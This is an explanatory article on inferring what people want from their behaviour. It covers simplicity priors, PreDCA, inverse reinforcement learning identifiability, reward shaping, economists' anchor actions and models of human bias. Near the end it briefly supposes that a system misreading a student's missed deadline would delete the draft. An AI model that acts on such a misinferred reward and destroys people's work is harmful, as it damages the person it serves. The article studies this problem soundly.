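Kokotajlo replied that this exception is exactly what they disagree about, because if the shortest program for Ben's behaviour already contains his wishes and weaknesses, listing his shortfalls takes almost no extra code. Armstrong accepted that there might be a short route from behaviour to mistakes, but took people's failure to find one as evidence against it. That evidence is modest, because nobody has the shortest program for a person's behaviour to inspect.

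Armstrong said that two bits of information would be enough to exclude all three degenerate pairs, but that other pairs almost as bad would then take their place, such as a greedy pair with an exception for Christmas. Excluding those takes more information, and he argued that by the time the designers have excluded every bad pair, they have more or less written the sensible one by hand.

The information needed to pick out the right program depends on how many rivals it has. In a footnote to the discussion, Armstrong observed that if n programs generate the behaviour and are no longer than the one that also generates the mistakes, picking out the right one takes log₂(n) bits. A thousand rivals require ten bits and a million require twenty. The designers need to add very little if the sensible pair is close to the shortest, but if it is a thousand bits longer, they may need to add about a thousand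 bits, all of them normative assumptions.

### Counting running time as well

Kolmogorov complexity doesn't depend on how long a program runs. Kokotajlo suggested that a prior for explaining a finite mind should also account for running time. Otherwise it might favour a short program that simulates a universe until somebody in it happens to write down what Ben does.

Running time also seems to count against the greedy pair. If the shop sells fifty things, the greedy planner has to check whether each one is what Ben would buy, and each check runs the program for Ben's policy again. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures, one that adds the running time to the program's length and one that adds only the logarithm of the running time.

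Neither measure excludes the indifferent pair, whose planner ignores the reward function and so runs about as fast as the policy itself. With the logarithmic measure, running fifty times as long adds only about six bits to the greedy pair's complexity. With the other measure, the extra time could add much more, so Armstrong and Mindermann let the planner read the source code of the reward function. When the code has the form "1 if this is what Ben would do, 0 otherwise", the planner extracts the program for Ben's policy and runs it once. The greedy and anti-greedy pairs are then hardly more complex than the policy alone. The proof is only a sketch, and like the original result, it shows that the degenerate pairs have low complexity but not that the sensible pair has high complexity.

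Armstrong and Mindermann discuss some other repairs. Limiting only the reward function's complexity does not help, because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function. Nor does limiting only the planner's complexity, because the greedy planner is about as simple as a planner can be. Requiring the planner and reward function to be similarly complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs. But a new pair could treat Ben as indifferent on weekdays and greedy on Sundays, dividing the complexity between planner and reward function in whatever proportion is required.

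### What survives of the argument

The title of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper claims more than they prove. They have not shown that a simplicity prior would choose the wrong pair, and Kokotajlo is right that the sensible pair could be the shortest. But designers who rely on simplicity alone have to assume that it is, and that their programming language favours the right sign. Brain research might eventually provide evidence about the first assumption, but Ben's behaviour can't test either. A difference of only twenty bits, in programs that may be millions of bits long, is also enough to make a designer confident in the wrong answer at odds of a million to one.

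### Simplicity combined with competence

We can do better if we also assume that people are fairly good at getting what they want. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, uses this assumption in a proposal called PreDCA, short for Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance. The AI system looks for agents that could have prevented its creation, works out which of them are human, and acts on their utility functions. (A utility function, written U, scores whole courses of events, whereas a reward function scores single steps.) *predca vanessa kosoy's alignment protocol* gives the formula for inferring them:

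Pr[U] ∝ 2^−K(U) / Pr[a random policy does at least as well by U as the observed one].

The numerator favours simple utility functions, and the denominator favours those that the person serves unusually well. If only one random policy in a thousand would serve U as well as Ben's policy does, U's weight is multiplied by a thousand, or about ten bits. We can call this number of bits Ben's competence at U, and subtract the complexity of U to get a score for U.

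Chess is a good test because its aim is easy to state and hard to achieve. Suppose Ben is a club player, and the program for his way of playing takes 50,000 bits. Suppose also that the rules of chess and a wish to win take 1,000 bits, and that one random policy in 2^20,000 plays as well as he does. Random policies are drawn from a simplicity prior, so a policy with a 50,000-bit program has a probability of about 2^−50,000. These numbers are invented to illustrate how the formula treats each explanation.

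| What Ben wants | Complexity of U, in bits | Competence, in bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | About 0 | 0 | About 0 |
| To make exactly the moves he makes | 50,000 | 50,000 | About 0 |
| To make any moves except those | 50,000 | 0 | −50,000 |
| To win at chess | 1,000 | 20,000 | 19,000 |
| To lose at chess | 1,000 | About 0 | −1,000 |

The first three rows correspond to the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs, and a wish to win beats all three. It also beats the reverse, a wish to lose, because Ben is very bad at losing. So the formula avoids all three degenerate pairs and gets the sign right.

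The result for the greedy pair depends on how we draw the random policies. One reader asked what would happen if every sequence of actions were equally likely. In that case, a utility function that rewards acting exactly like Ben's brain takes only as many bits as a description of the brain, but Ben's competence at it grows with every action he takes. Over a long enough life, his competence exceeds that number of bits, and the formula implies that all Ben wants is to behave like Ben. Drawing policies from a simplicity prior prevents this, because his competence at being himself can then hardly exceed the complexity of his own policy. So the designers have to choose the right distribution of random policies as well as the right prior over utility functions.

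The sign depends on the designers' hardcoded assumption that people do better than chance at getting what they want. This is easy to get wrong. The post explaining PreDCA originally had the inequality in the denominator the wrong way round, because Kosoy works with losses, which an agent tries to minimise, and the post uses utilities. A reader noticed that the formula would then give a low weight to anything a person was good at achieving. Observing people's behaviour would not have exposed the error, because the two versions differ only in what they imply people want.

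The assumption is very safe for chess, but less so for lunch. The formula gives a little credit, perhaps twenty bits, to a wish for cake, because Ben buys cake every weekday and most random policies do not. It gives none to a wish for salad, because any policy provides at least as much salad as his. If the two wishes are equally simple, the formula favours cake by about a million to one. If Ben wants salad but is weak-willed, the formula will assign high confidence to the wrong answer, because it cannot distinguish consistently failing to get something from not wanting it.

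Another reader pointed out a problem that arises even when people are competent. One utility function might measure happiness by certain chemical states in the brain, while a more careful one gives no value to keeping people happy as brains in vats. Ordinary people would do about equally well by both, since hardly anything they do bears on the difference. The chemical version is simpler, so it gets more weight. But the difference would matter for an AI system powerful enough to put brains in vats, because the two functions value that outcome differently.

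Kosoy conjectured that if a policy counts as intelligent enough under two utility functions, the best behaviour for one is nearly the best for the other, so it would not matter much which one a helper used. She saw this as opposed to Armstrong's thesis. She later wrote that her formal statement was probably false, though another version might work. She also suspects that the utility functions of imperfect agents are somewhat ambiguous, and that a system could resolve the ambiguity arbitrarily or cautiously.

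### Preferences in a world without labelled agents

An earlier definition uses the same two ingredients in a setting where nobody has even marked out the agents. Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, wanted a mathematical statement of the moral view that we should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible. His model world is a cellular automaton, a set of cells whose values change in steps according to a fixed rule. A rock or a person in such a world is just a pattern of cell values, which he calls a structure. For a structure *str* and a utility function u, he uses Bayes' rule:

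P(u | str) = P(str | u) P(u) / P(str).

P(u) is a simplicity prior. P(str | u) is the probability that an approximately rational agent who wanted to maximise u would choose to put this structure into the world. If many other structures would serve u just as well, each is less likely to be chosen, so P(str | u) has much the same effect as Kosoy's denominator. Oesterheld gives the example of entropy, which tends to increase whatever structure is present. The fact that a structure increases entropy is therefore little evidence that it wants to.

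The counterpart of the indifferent pair is a utility function that is constant across all histories. Oesterheld wants meaningless structures to be assigned this function, since a rock has no preferences and should make no difference to moral decisions. The anti-greedy pair and any other reversed utility function do badly, because a roughly rational agent would be unlikely to choose a structure that always defeats its own purpose.

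The greedy pair corresponds to a utility function made to measure for the structure, such as "let this exact pattern exist". Oesterheld relies on the simplicity prior to penalise it, but the penalty is not always large enough. Suppose a structure has 1,000 cells, each on or off, and 2^600 of the possible structures equally satisfy a wish that takes 50 bits to state. If the agent chooses evenly among those, the wish has a weight of 2^−600 × 2^−50 = 2^−650. The made-to-measure function has a likelihood of 1, so its weight depends only on how long the pattern takes to describe. If the description takes 1,000 bits, the function's weight is 2^−1,000, far below that of the ordinary wish. But if the pattern is repetitive and takes only 400 bits, the function's weight is 2^−400, which is greater than the wish's. The reader found the same weakness in Kosoy's formula with evenly distributed policies.

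Oesterheld defines a structure's welfare as the average of all the utility functions, weighted by their probabilities, instead of picking a single one. If Ben wants cake with probability 3/4 and salad with probability 1/4, a day with cake counts as 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × (−1) = 1/2. Averaging makes a mistake about the sign less dangerous, but it has the strange consequence that Ben's interests would count for nothing if u and −u were equally probable, because they would cancel out.

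The assumption of approximate rationality prevents this. Oesterheld takes it from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means explaining a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. Oesterheld leaves the exact probabilities open and notes that philosophers' disagreements about decision theory make it hard to define rational choice formally.

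## How much does assuming rational behaviour settle?

The theorem about preferences does not specify the planner, so the obvious remedy is to specify one. Suppose the designers assume that Ben always does what is best for him. Since he eats cake on weekdays, they can then rule out that he would rather have salad on those days. The assumption excludes every anti-rational account, so it determines the sign of the reward function.

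Assuming that Ben is rational does not rule out that he is indifferent. If everything is worth the same to him, buying cake every day is optimal, and so is any other choice. Ng and Russell noted in 2000 that a constant reward makes every policy optimal, so it fits whatever an optimal agent does.

### What an optimal agent's choices reveal

Ng and Russell also found the exact condition for a reward function to fit optimal behaviour in a known environment. Give each state a reward and list these rewards in a vector R. Let P_π be the table of probabilities of moving from one state to another when the agent follows its policy π, and P_a the same table when it takes action a instead. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number below 1 that shrinks the value of a reward for each step the agent has to wait. Then π is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

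(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0,

where I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹ R lists the total discounted reward from each state if the agent carries on as usual. The first bracket compares where the usual action leads with where a leads. In words, the agent never gains by departing from its usual action.

These are linear inequalities, so the reward functions that satisfy them usually fill a region, which always includes R = 0. A method that has to return one reward function needs a rule for choosing among them. Ng and Russell chose the one under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. That rule is a hardcoded assumption, and more observation of the same agent in the same environment can't test it.

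Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide the ambiguity into two kinds. *Representational* ambiguity comes from the way rewards are written down. Adding the same number to every state's reward, or multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, does not change the agent's decisions in any environment, so the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) describe the same incentives. Amin and Singh also count the constant reward as representational ambiguity. *Experimental* ambiguity remains when the agent has never faced a choice that would distinguish two sets of incentives.

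A researcher can remove experimental ambiguity by changing the environment. Amin and Singh prove that a small, logarithmic number of experiments is enough if the researcher can impose any rules for moving between a fixed set of states. A psychologist can do some of this by rearranging a mouse's maze. If the researcher must choose from a fixed list of environments, picking the most informative one each time does nearly as well as the best possible plan.

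Assuming rationality lets the observer learn much more. The observer learned nothing about Ben's wishes from watching him in a hundred shops when his planner was unknown, but with the planner fixed, the observer can use each new shop to test a guess about what he wants. Only the constant reward can never be ruled out, because it makes the agent indifferent, and an indifferent agent may do anything. Amin and Singh therefore require a method to find the right answer only for agents who are not indifferent.

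### What random mistakes add

Boltzmann rationality takes care of indifference as well. A Boltzmann agent who wanted nothing would choose at random, so regular habits rule that explanation out. The frequency of each choice also shows how strong the preference is. Taking logarithms in the Boltzmann formula gives

log [P(a | s) / P(a′ | s)] = β [Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)].

Suppose Ana turns right outside her office on 83% of days and left on the other 17%, and the designers have set β at 0.1 per minute. Turning right is then worth 16 minutes more to her than turning left.

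However, Q adds the immediate reward to all later rewards. Ana may turn right because the turn itself is quick or because of the road it leads to. We can infer the gap of 16 from her choices, but not how much of it comes from the turn and how much from the road.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much this leaves open. Their agent follows the Boltzmann formula, and the observer knows its policy π, the discount factor, β and the probabilities of moving between states. The observer can pick any number v(s) for each state. Exactly one reward function then produces π and makes v(s) the value of being in state s:

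R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)],

where E[v(s′)] is the average value of the state that follows. Suppose a town has 1,000 junctions with three exits each. It has 3,000 unknown rewards. The three probabilities at each junction add up to 1, so Ana's policy supplies only 2,000 independent facts, and one number per junction remains free.

If the observer sets every v(s) to zero, the formula reduces to (1/β) log π(a | s), so Ana's reward for a turn depends only on how often she takes it. This is the greedy pair, adapted to an agent who makes random mistakes. It fits her trips perfectly and implies that she never thinks beyond the next turn. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods tacitly assume such a short-sighted agent.

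### Reward shaping

Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell had described the same freedom in 1999, while studying how to give artificial agents extra rewards that guide their learning without changing what is best for them. Researchers call this *reward shaping*. It replaces R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state and Φ (phi), the *potential*, can give any number to each state.

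The additions mostly cancel out over a trip. The first step, from s₀ to s₁, adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The next step counts for γ times as much, so it adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and the two terms in Φ(s₁) cancel. If the destination has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) is left. This depends on where the trip starts and not on the route, so it doesn't change any choice.

For example, suppose a left turn outside Ana's office leads to the lake road and a right turn to the ring road. Both roads go to her home. Her true reward R is −1 per minute, and γ is 0.9. The shaped reward R′ uses a potential of 20 for the lake road and zero everywhere else.

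| | Left turn | Lake road | Right turn | Ring road | Total for going left | Total for going right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | −12 | −20 | −5 | −10 | −12 + 0.9 × (−20) = −30 | −5 + 0.9 × (−10) = −14 |
| R′ | 6 | −40 | −5 | −10 | 6 + 0.9 × (−40) = −30 | −5 + 0.9 × (−10) = −14 |

Under R, Ana wants to spend as little time in the car as possible. Under R′, she enjoys turning towards the lake but then finds the lake road twice as unpleasant as its length would suggest. Each route has the same total reward under R and R′, so with either one an optimal Ana always turns right and a Boltzmann Ana turns right on 83% of days. Observing more trips on these roads therefore would not show which reward is hers.

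Suppose the council closes the lake road and diverts traffic from the left turn onto the ring road. Under Ana's true reward, going left now has a value of −12 − 0.9 × 10 = −21 and going right still has a value of −14, so she should turn right. A system that has learned R′ calculates 6 − 9 = −3 for going left and −14 for going right, so it recommends turning left, which gives a regret of 7 on every trip.

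The mistake comes from the 6 that the system stored for a left turn, which includes 18 points of credit for reaching the lake road. Ana no longer reaches it. If the left turn had led to the lake road on only half of the days, the stored number would have included the average credit of 9 points. A system that kept a separate reward for each next state would have avoided the error, because shaping in that full form is harmless in every environment. But none of the left turns in Ana's old trips ended on the ring road, so the system could not have learned the reward for that outcome from them.

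Rawat and Rust describe the same danger for a self-driving car. If its designers learn a reward function from city traffic and fail to separate what drivers want from how city traffic moves, the car may drive well in the city but badly in the country.

### What extra observations would settle it?

The system could have discovered its mistake by observing Ana during the diversion that misled it. After the lake road closes, she will mostly keep turning right if her reward is R, but will start turning left if it is R′. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that if an agent has the same reward function in two environments, and the probabilities of moving between states differ sufficiently, its policies in the two environments together determine the reward function up to an added constant.

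Counting unknowns and equations shows why this is plausible. With n states and k actions, the observer now has 2n unknown values, one per state in each environment. But the same reward must be consistent with both policies for every state and action, which gives n × k equations. The equations are redundant if the two environments are too alike.

Cao and colleagues show that two discount factors in a single environment have the same effect. Suppose Ana becomes less patient and γ falls to 0.5. Under R, going left is now worth −12 − 10 = −22 and going right is worth −5 − 5 = −10, so she turns right on 77% of days. Under R′, going left is worth 6 − 20 = −14 and going right is worth −10, so she turns right on 60% of days. This would be easy to arrange with an artificial agent, but with Ana the observer would have to know how patient she was before and after, and be sure that nothing else about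 her had changed.

These theorems also assume that the observer knows each policy exactly. If γ fell only from 0.9 to 0.89, R would predict right turns on 83.1% of days and R′ on 82.8%. Telling these rates apart would take roughly 70,000 trips, or about 190 years of daily driving. Rawat and Rust cite a 2024 result by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, which shows that with finite data, the error in the recovered reward depends on how much the environments differ, not just whether they differ.

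Designers who can't change the environment can restrict the reward function instead. One common restriction is that rewards depend only on where Ana is, not on what she does there. This helps, but it fails for some road layouts. In a town where every road between junctions crosses the river, suppose the reward falls by 10 at every junction on the east bank and rises by 9 at every junction on the west bank. With γ at 0.9, this is shaping with a potential of 10 on the east bank, so Ana's behaviour stays the same. She changes banks at every step, so her choices can't show which bank she likes. A single road between two junctions on the same bank would give her a choice about which bank to be on.

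*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives the general condition: state-only rewards are identifiable up to a constant only if no non-constant potential shifts all the actions at each state equally. Kim and colleagues reached a related condition in 2021 for Boltzmann-type agents. Rawat and Rust report that it requires the graph of possible moves to be "coverable", which roughly concerns whether the agent can reach all of it, and aperiodic, which means that no whole number above 1 divides the length of every loop. The river town fails the aperiodicity requirement because all its loops have even length.

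Adversarial IRL uses the state-only restriction to learn the reward and the potential separately. Its inventors, Fu and colleagues, tested it in 2018 on a simulated four-legged ant. When they disabled two of its legs, an ant trained by a rival imitation method failed completely, while an ant using the learned reward found a new way to crawl. According to Kang, the method's guarantee holds only if the reward depends only on the state, each action has a single certain result, the graph of moves meets a condition on connections and coverage, and training reaches an exact solution. If any of these fails, the shaping ambiguity returns, and traffic alone would make the results of actions uncertain.

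### Fixing the reward of one action

Economists tackle the same problem with *dynamic discrete choice* models, which they use to infer what people want from a series of decisions that each affect later options. John Rust's 1987 study of when to replace bus engines is a standard example. Kang proves that, with suitable settings, these models and the Boltzmann-type models of machine learning predict exactly the same behaviour, so they can't be distinguished using any record of choices.

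But they explain that behaviour differently. In the economists' model, Ana always does what is best for her, but she knows things that the observer does not. She may need to buy milk on the 17% of days when she turns left. Many machine-learning researchers would treat the same left turns as random mistakes. A helper built on that explanation should talk Ana out of turning left, while one built on the economists' explanation should leave her alone. So researchers who agree on the Boltzmann formula and every number in it still need a normative assumption about what the randomness means.

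Economists also knew that choices do not uniquely determine the reward function. Rawat and Rust credit several proofs of this, including one by Rust in 1994 and one by Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002. Kang reports that Magnac and Thesmar showed that, for a given discount factor and given transition probabilities, two reward functions predict the same choices only if they differ by a potential. Cao and colleagues gave the corresponding result for machine learning in 2021.

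The economists' usual solution is to declare the reward of one *anchor action* in each state. In the bus study, the anchor is replacing the engine, and the model specifies in advance what that costs. One declared reward per state supplies exactly the number of facts that the choices leave out. The remaining rewards follow in three steps:

1. The value V(s) of each state has to satisfy V(s) = R(s, anchor) + γE[V(s′)] − (1/β) log π(anchor | s), where E averages over the states that follow the anchor action. With one such equation per state, there is a single solution.
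2. The frequency of every other action shows how much better or worse it is than the anchor, which gives its Q.
3. Subtracting the discounted value of what follows from Q leaves the action's immediate reward.

For Ana, suppose the designers declare −5 for the right turn, −20 for the lake road and −10 for the ring road. Going right is then worth −14. Her 83% implies that going left is worth 16 less, or −30. The lake road accounts for −18 of this, so the left turn itself is worth −12, which is correct.

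But if the designers mistakenly declare −40 for the lake road, the road contributes −36 to the total of −30, and the same steps give the left turn a reward of 6. The result is R′, the reward function that sent Ana the wrong way after the diversion.

Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, because the model can still represent any pattern of choices. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous", because a model with the wrong anchor can fit past choices perfectly and still make wrong predictions about new environments. Both descriptions are accurate. The danger arises partly because any anchor can fit any choices, so the designers could never tell from Ana's trips that they had chosen a bad one.

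Some anchors are much easier to defend than others. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of people reading serial fiction, in which Lee and colleagues set a reader's reward to zero from the point where they give up on a story. This is plausible, because a reader who has left gets nothing more from the story.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) extends the idea to cases with no natural anchor. Designers can specify the average reward over several actions in each state, using weights they choose. In medicine, they could take this average from records of how patients fared under standard care. This adds evidence about results to the evidence about choices, but it assumes the recorded results measure what matters to the people concerned.

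### When the ambiguity does no harm

A helper doesn't always need to know the exact reward function. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) compare data sources and uses of the learned reward by their *invariances*, the changes to a reward function that don't affect them. The data may leave the reward function ambiguous, but this is harmless for a given use if every change that doesn't affect the data also doesn't affect that use.

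Planning on unchanged roads passes this test. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* includes a proof that all the reward functions that remain possible agree on the difference in value between any two policies, as long as the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay the same. Under both R and R′, the value of going left is 16 lower for Ana than the value of going right. If her left turns are mistakes, the system can improve on her driving by telling her to turn right every day, even though it doesn't know which reward function is hers.

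Whether the system can distinguish R from R′ also depends on the data it collects. Suppose it asks Ana to compare whole trips home. R and R′ give each trip the same total, so her answers will not distinguish them. If it asks her to compare just the two turns, ignoring what comes afterwards, R implies that she prefers the right turn by 7 and R′ implies that she prefers the left turn by 11. Her answer would then distinguish them, provided she understood the question that way.

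Predictions about new situations, which economists call *counterfactuals*, also vary in how much they depend on the unknown part. Suppose the council puts a toll on the right turn that is as unwelcome to Ana as 20 extra minutes. Going right is now worth −34 under both R and R′ and going left is still worth −30, so both predict that she will mostly turn left. The shaping terms still cancel because the toll only adds a known amount to the reward. The diversion was different because it changed where the turn led. Rawat and Rust cite Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) and van der Laan and colleagues (2026), who show that important classes of counterfactuals likewise don't depend on the unknown part.

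The toll calculation requires knowing that the toll is worth 20 minutes to Ana. If she has never paid a toll, her trips can't reveal that figure. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of research on how people choose routes and plan their days, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn that a reward function can reproduce present behaviour and still poorly predict the effects of a toll or a road closure.

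There is some evidence that such predictions can succeed. Rawat and Rust cite a 2006 study by Todd and Wolpin of a field experiment in Mexico that subsidised sending children to school. Todd and Wolpin fitted a model to the control group and accurately predicted how the subsidy would change the treated group's behaviour. A subsidy is more like a toll of known size than a new road layout, so the result is encouraging only for predictions about changes of that kind.

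### Route planning in Google Maps

The largest published use of IRL on real behaviour is in route planning. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a method that works on a road network with hundreds of millions of states. Rawat and Rust give the model's size as 360 million parameters, learned from 110 million trips. The method improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24% worldwide.

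The designers did not have enough computing power to model every driver as a Boltzmann agent for the whole of every trip. Allowing for random choices makes a planner more robust, but it takes much more computation than assuming drivers always take the best route. Their method combines the two approaches, and a setting called the planning horizon controls the balance. Limits on computation therefore partly determined which model of human rationality the system assumed.

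The improvement is good evidence that assuming roughly rational drivers helps in recommending routes, but weaker evidence that the 360 million parameters describe what drivers want. A given turn nearly always leads to the same road, and most roads don't change from one month to the next, so a reward function with the wrong potential would usually recommend the same routes. Rawat and Rust give a similar explanation for the success of a study of Shanghai taxi trips, where the roads were predictable and the aim was to match observed trips. Tran and colleagues found little evidence across route-choice research about how learned rewards perform after real interventions or on a different road network.

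### What if the agent's beliefs are unknown too?

All of these calculations assume that Ana knows where the roads lead. The general form of this assumption, which economists call *rational expectations*, is that people's beliefs about the results of their actions match the true probabilities. If Ana turns left because she wrongly thinks the ring road is blocked, a system that assumes rational expectations will overestimate how much she likes the lake road. Rawat and Rust point out that methods which learn directly from recorded moves, without a model of the environment, make the same assumption implicitly.

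An observer who is sure of the reward can instead infer beliefs. Anderson and colleagues did this in 2025 with professional tennis players. They assumed that a server wants to win the game, and used the direction of each serve to estimate what the server believed about the chances of winning. They attributed the players' poor choices to distorted beliefs. Rawat and Rust say that there is relatively little work on distinguishing such beliefs from an inability to find the best action.

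Knowing an AI system's reward and that it optimises perfectly isn't enough to predict its behaviour in a new environment. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study a system whose goal the observer knows and which always picks the action it expects to be best. They assume that the system has correct beliefs about the results of its actions in its training environment. The observer does not know the system's *world model*, its internal account of what causes what.

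Their main example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments. In training, 40% of patients have healthy blood pressure. All of these patients do well on treatment 1, but only half do well on treatment 0. The two treatments work equally well for the other patients, so the overall share who do well is 0.2 higher on treatment 1. The system then moves to a clinic where another drug gives every patient healthy blood pressure, and the question is which treatment it will choose there.

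The training data do not show how the other 60% of patients would respond with healthy blood pressure. The system could believe that treatment 1 would work for all of them and treatment 0 for none, or the reverse. Its overall estimate of treatment 1's advantage could therefore be anything from 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. Since the range includes both negative and positive numbers, the observer cannot rule out either choice.

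Bellot and colleagues derive the exact condition under which such a range does rule out an action. The range narrows with more training environments and widens with weaker assumptions. Allowing the system's beliefs to be slightly wrong widened the range in this example to between −0.55 and 0.88. If the system knows that some part of its environment has changed but not how, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any action.

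## Can a system learn people's biases from weaker assumptions?

If designers assume that Ben is rational apart from random slips, the system treats every regular weakness as a wish, so it infers that he wants the cake he can't resist. Designers can instead try to infer his biases and his wishes together. Because of the theorem, they still need an assumption about the planner, but it can be weaker than full rationality.

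### A menu of known biases

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015), the restaurant study that Armstrong and Mindermann discussed, assumes that a person's planner is on a short list. The person may have false beliefs about which restaurants are open, may make Boltzmann-random mistakes, and may discount the future hyperbolically.

Under *hyperbolic discounting*, a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience. Take k = 1 and let each step be a day. Then $110 tomorrow counts for $55, so the person prefers $100 today. But $110 in 31 days counts for $3.44 and $100 in 30 days for $3.23, so the person plans to wait the extra day for $110. On the thirtieth day, they change their mind and prefer the $100. A *naive* agent doesn't foresee this change, while a *sophisticated* agent does and plans around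 it.

In one task, a diner walks past the turning to a nearby doughnut shop, heads for a vegetarian café, and then stops on the way at a second branch of the shop. The route is odd whatever the diner wants, since anyone who wanted a doughnut should have gone to the nearer branch. Naive discounting explains it, whereas a sophisticated diner with the same tastes would take a longer street to the café to avoid passing the doughnuts.

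Such a route can narrow down how much the diner values the café. Suppose a doughnut is worth 7 and k is 1. The nearer branch is five steps from the start, the second branch is six, and the café is eight. At the start, the nearer doughnut counts for 7/6 and the café for a ninth of its value, so a naive diner sets off for the café only if it is worth more than 10.5. At the door of the second branch, a doughnut counts for the full 7 and the café for a third of its value, so the diner stops only if the café is worth less than 21. The café must therefore be worth between 10.5 and 21, more than the doughnut the diner ate.

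Evans and colleagues gave equal prior weight, within fixed limits, to every combination of tastes, beliefs, type of discounting, impatience and noise. They then used Bayes' rule to find which combinations best explained a route. Several usually remained plausible. For instance, the diner who walked past the nearer branch may not have known it was open.

They compared the results with human judgments in three experiments. In the first, 120 people were told that the diner had accurate beliefs and had already seen evidence that the diner preferred the café. They rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation. In the second, which didn't give this background, 31 people explained the naive route in their own words and 40 explained the sophisticated one. The model and the judges agreed on the top three explanations for each route, and both ranked false beliefs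 and simple preferences above temptation.

In the third experiment, 50 people judged the preferences of a diner who chose doughnuts twice and the café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the diner preferred the café, and 54% of the judges thought so too. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts. The margin of error on the judges' figure was 7 percentage points, so they may have been evenly split, but they clearly didn't just count choices.

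The experiments are good evidence that the menu captures how people explain one another's behaviour. They can't show that those explanations are correct, and Evans and colleagues listed as a priority finding a better standard than human opinion. The figure of 0.59 also depends partly on the prior the designers chose, and rises if they give less weight to high noise.

### A known bias can still hide the reward

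A system may be unable to work out what would be best for a person even if the only model of their biases it considers is the correct one. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that this can happen when the system knows exactly how the person discounts the future and has unlimited data.

Their paper includes an example about a gym. Suppose Ben, a naive hyperbolic discounter with k = 1, can buy a membership or go home. If he buys it, he can exercise or go home, and if he exercises, he enjoys the benefits one step later. Going home is always worth 0. The first column of numbers below uses the paper's rewards, and the second uses a different reward function that produces exactly the same behaviour.

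| | Ben wants to be fit | Ben likes being a member |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for buying | −1 | 1 |
| Reward for exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Reward for the benefits | 30 | 0 |
| How buying looks to him at the desk | −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 | 1, since he plans to skip the exercise |
| How exercising looks once he has joined | −16 + 30/2 = −1 | −1 + 0/2 = −1 |
| Best plan without discounting | Buy and exercise, for a total of 13 | Buy and go home, for a total of 1 |

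In both cases, Ben tends to buy the membership and then not use it. A Boltzmann version of him makes any given choice with the same probability under both reward functions, because the differences in how much he values his options are the same. But a helper that plans for Ben without his impatience should get him to the gym in the first case and leave him alone in the second.

Skalse and Abate prove that in nearly every environment with episodes of limited length, any true reward function has an alternative that produces the same behaviour but has a different best policy under exponential discounting, the ordinary kind with a fixed γ. The only exception is when both kinds of discounting reduce a reward one step away by the same factor.

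Changing the environment can help here, as it did with rational agents. Suppose the exercise room closes for repairs but the gym keeps selling memberships. If Ben wants to be fit, buying is now worth −1 and he will mostly stop. If he likes being a member, buying is still worth 1 and he will mostly keep buying.

### Learning the planner as a neural network

A list of possible biases can also omit the one that matters. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. If hyperbolic discounting is the only bias on the list, a system may conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

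Shah and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to act as the planner. Its inputs are a map and a reward function, and its output is a policy. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in sufficiently similar environments, and they favoured simple planners. This does not exclude the anti-rational explanation, so they added one of two further assumptions:

1. The true reward function is known for some tasks. The system trains the planner on those tasks, holds it fixed, and adjusts the rewards in the other tasks until the planner reproduces the person's behaviour.
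2. The person is close to optimal. The system first trains the planner to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the person.

They tested both methods on simulated people in 14-by-14 grids with seven squares that were pleasant or unpleasant to varying degrees. One simulated person was optimal. The others were a naive discounter, a sophisticated discounter, one who looked only a few steps ahead, one who overestimated the chance that a move would work as intended, and one who underestimated it. Each also had a noisy version, for twelve people in all. The reward scores below are the true reward earned by planning with the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum. The last column is the accuracy of predictions in new grids with the same rewards but different walls.

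| Source of the planner | Reward score, all twelve people | Reward score, optimal person | Moves predicted, optimal person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Trained to be optimal, then adjusted with the rewards | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Assumed to be Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Assumed to be optimal | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
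| Learned together with the rewards, with no optimal start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |

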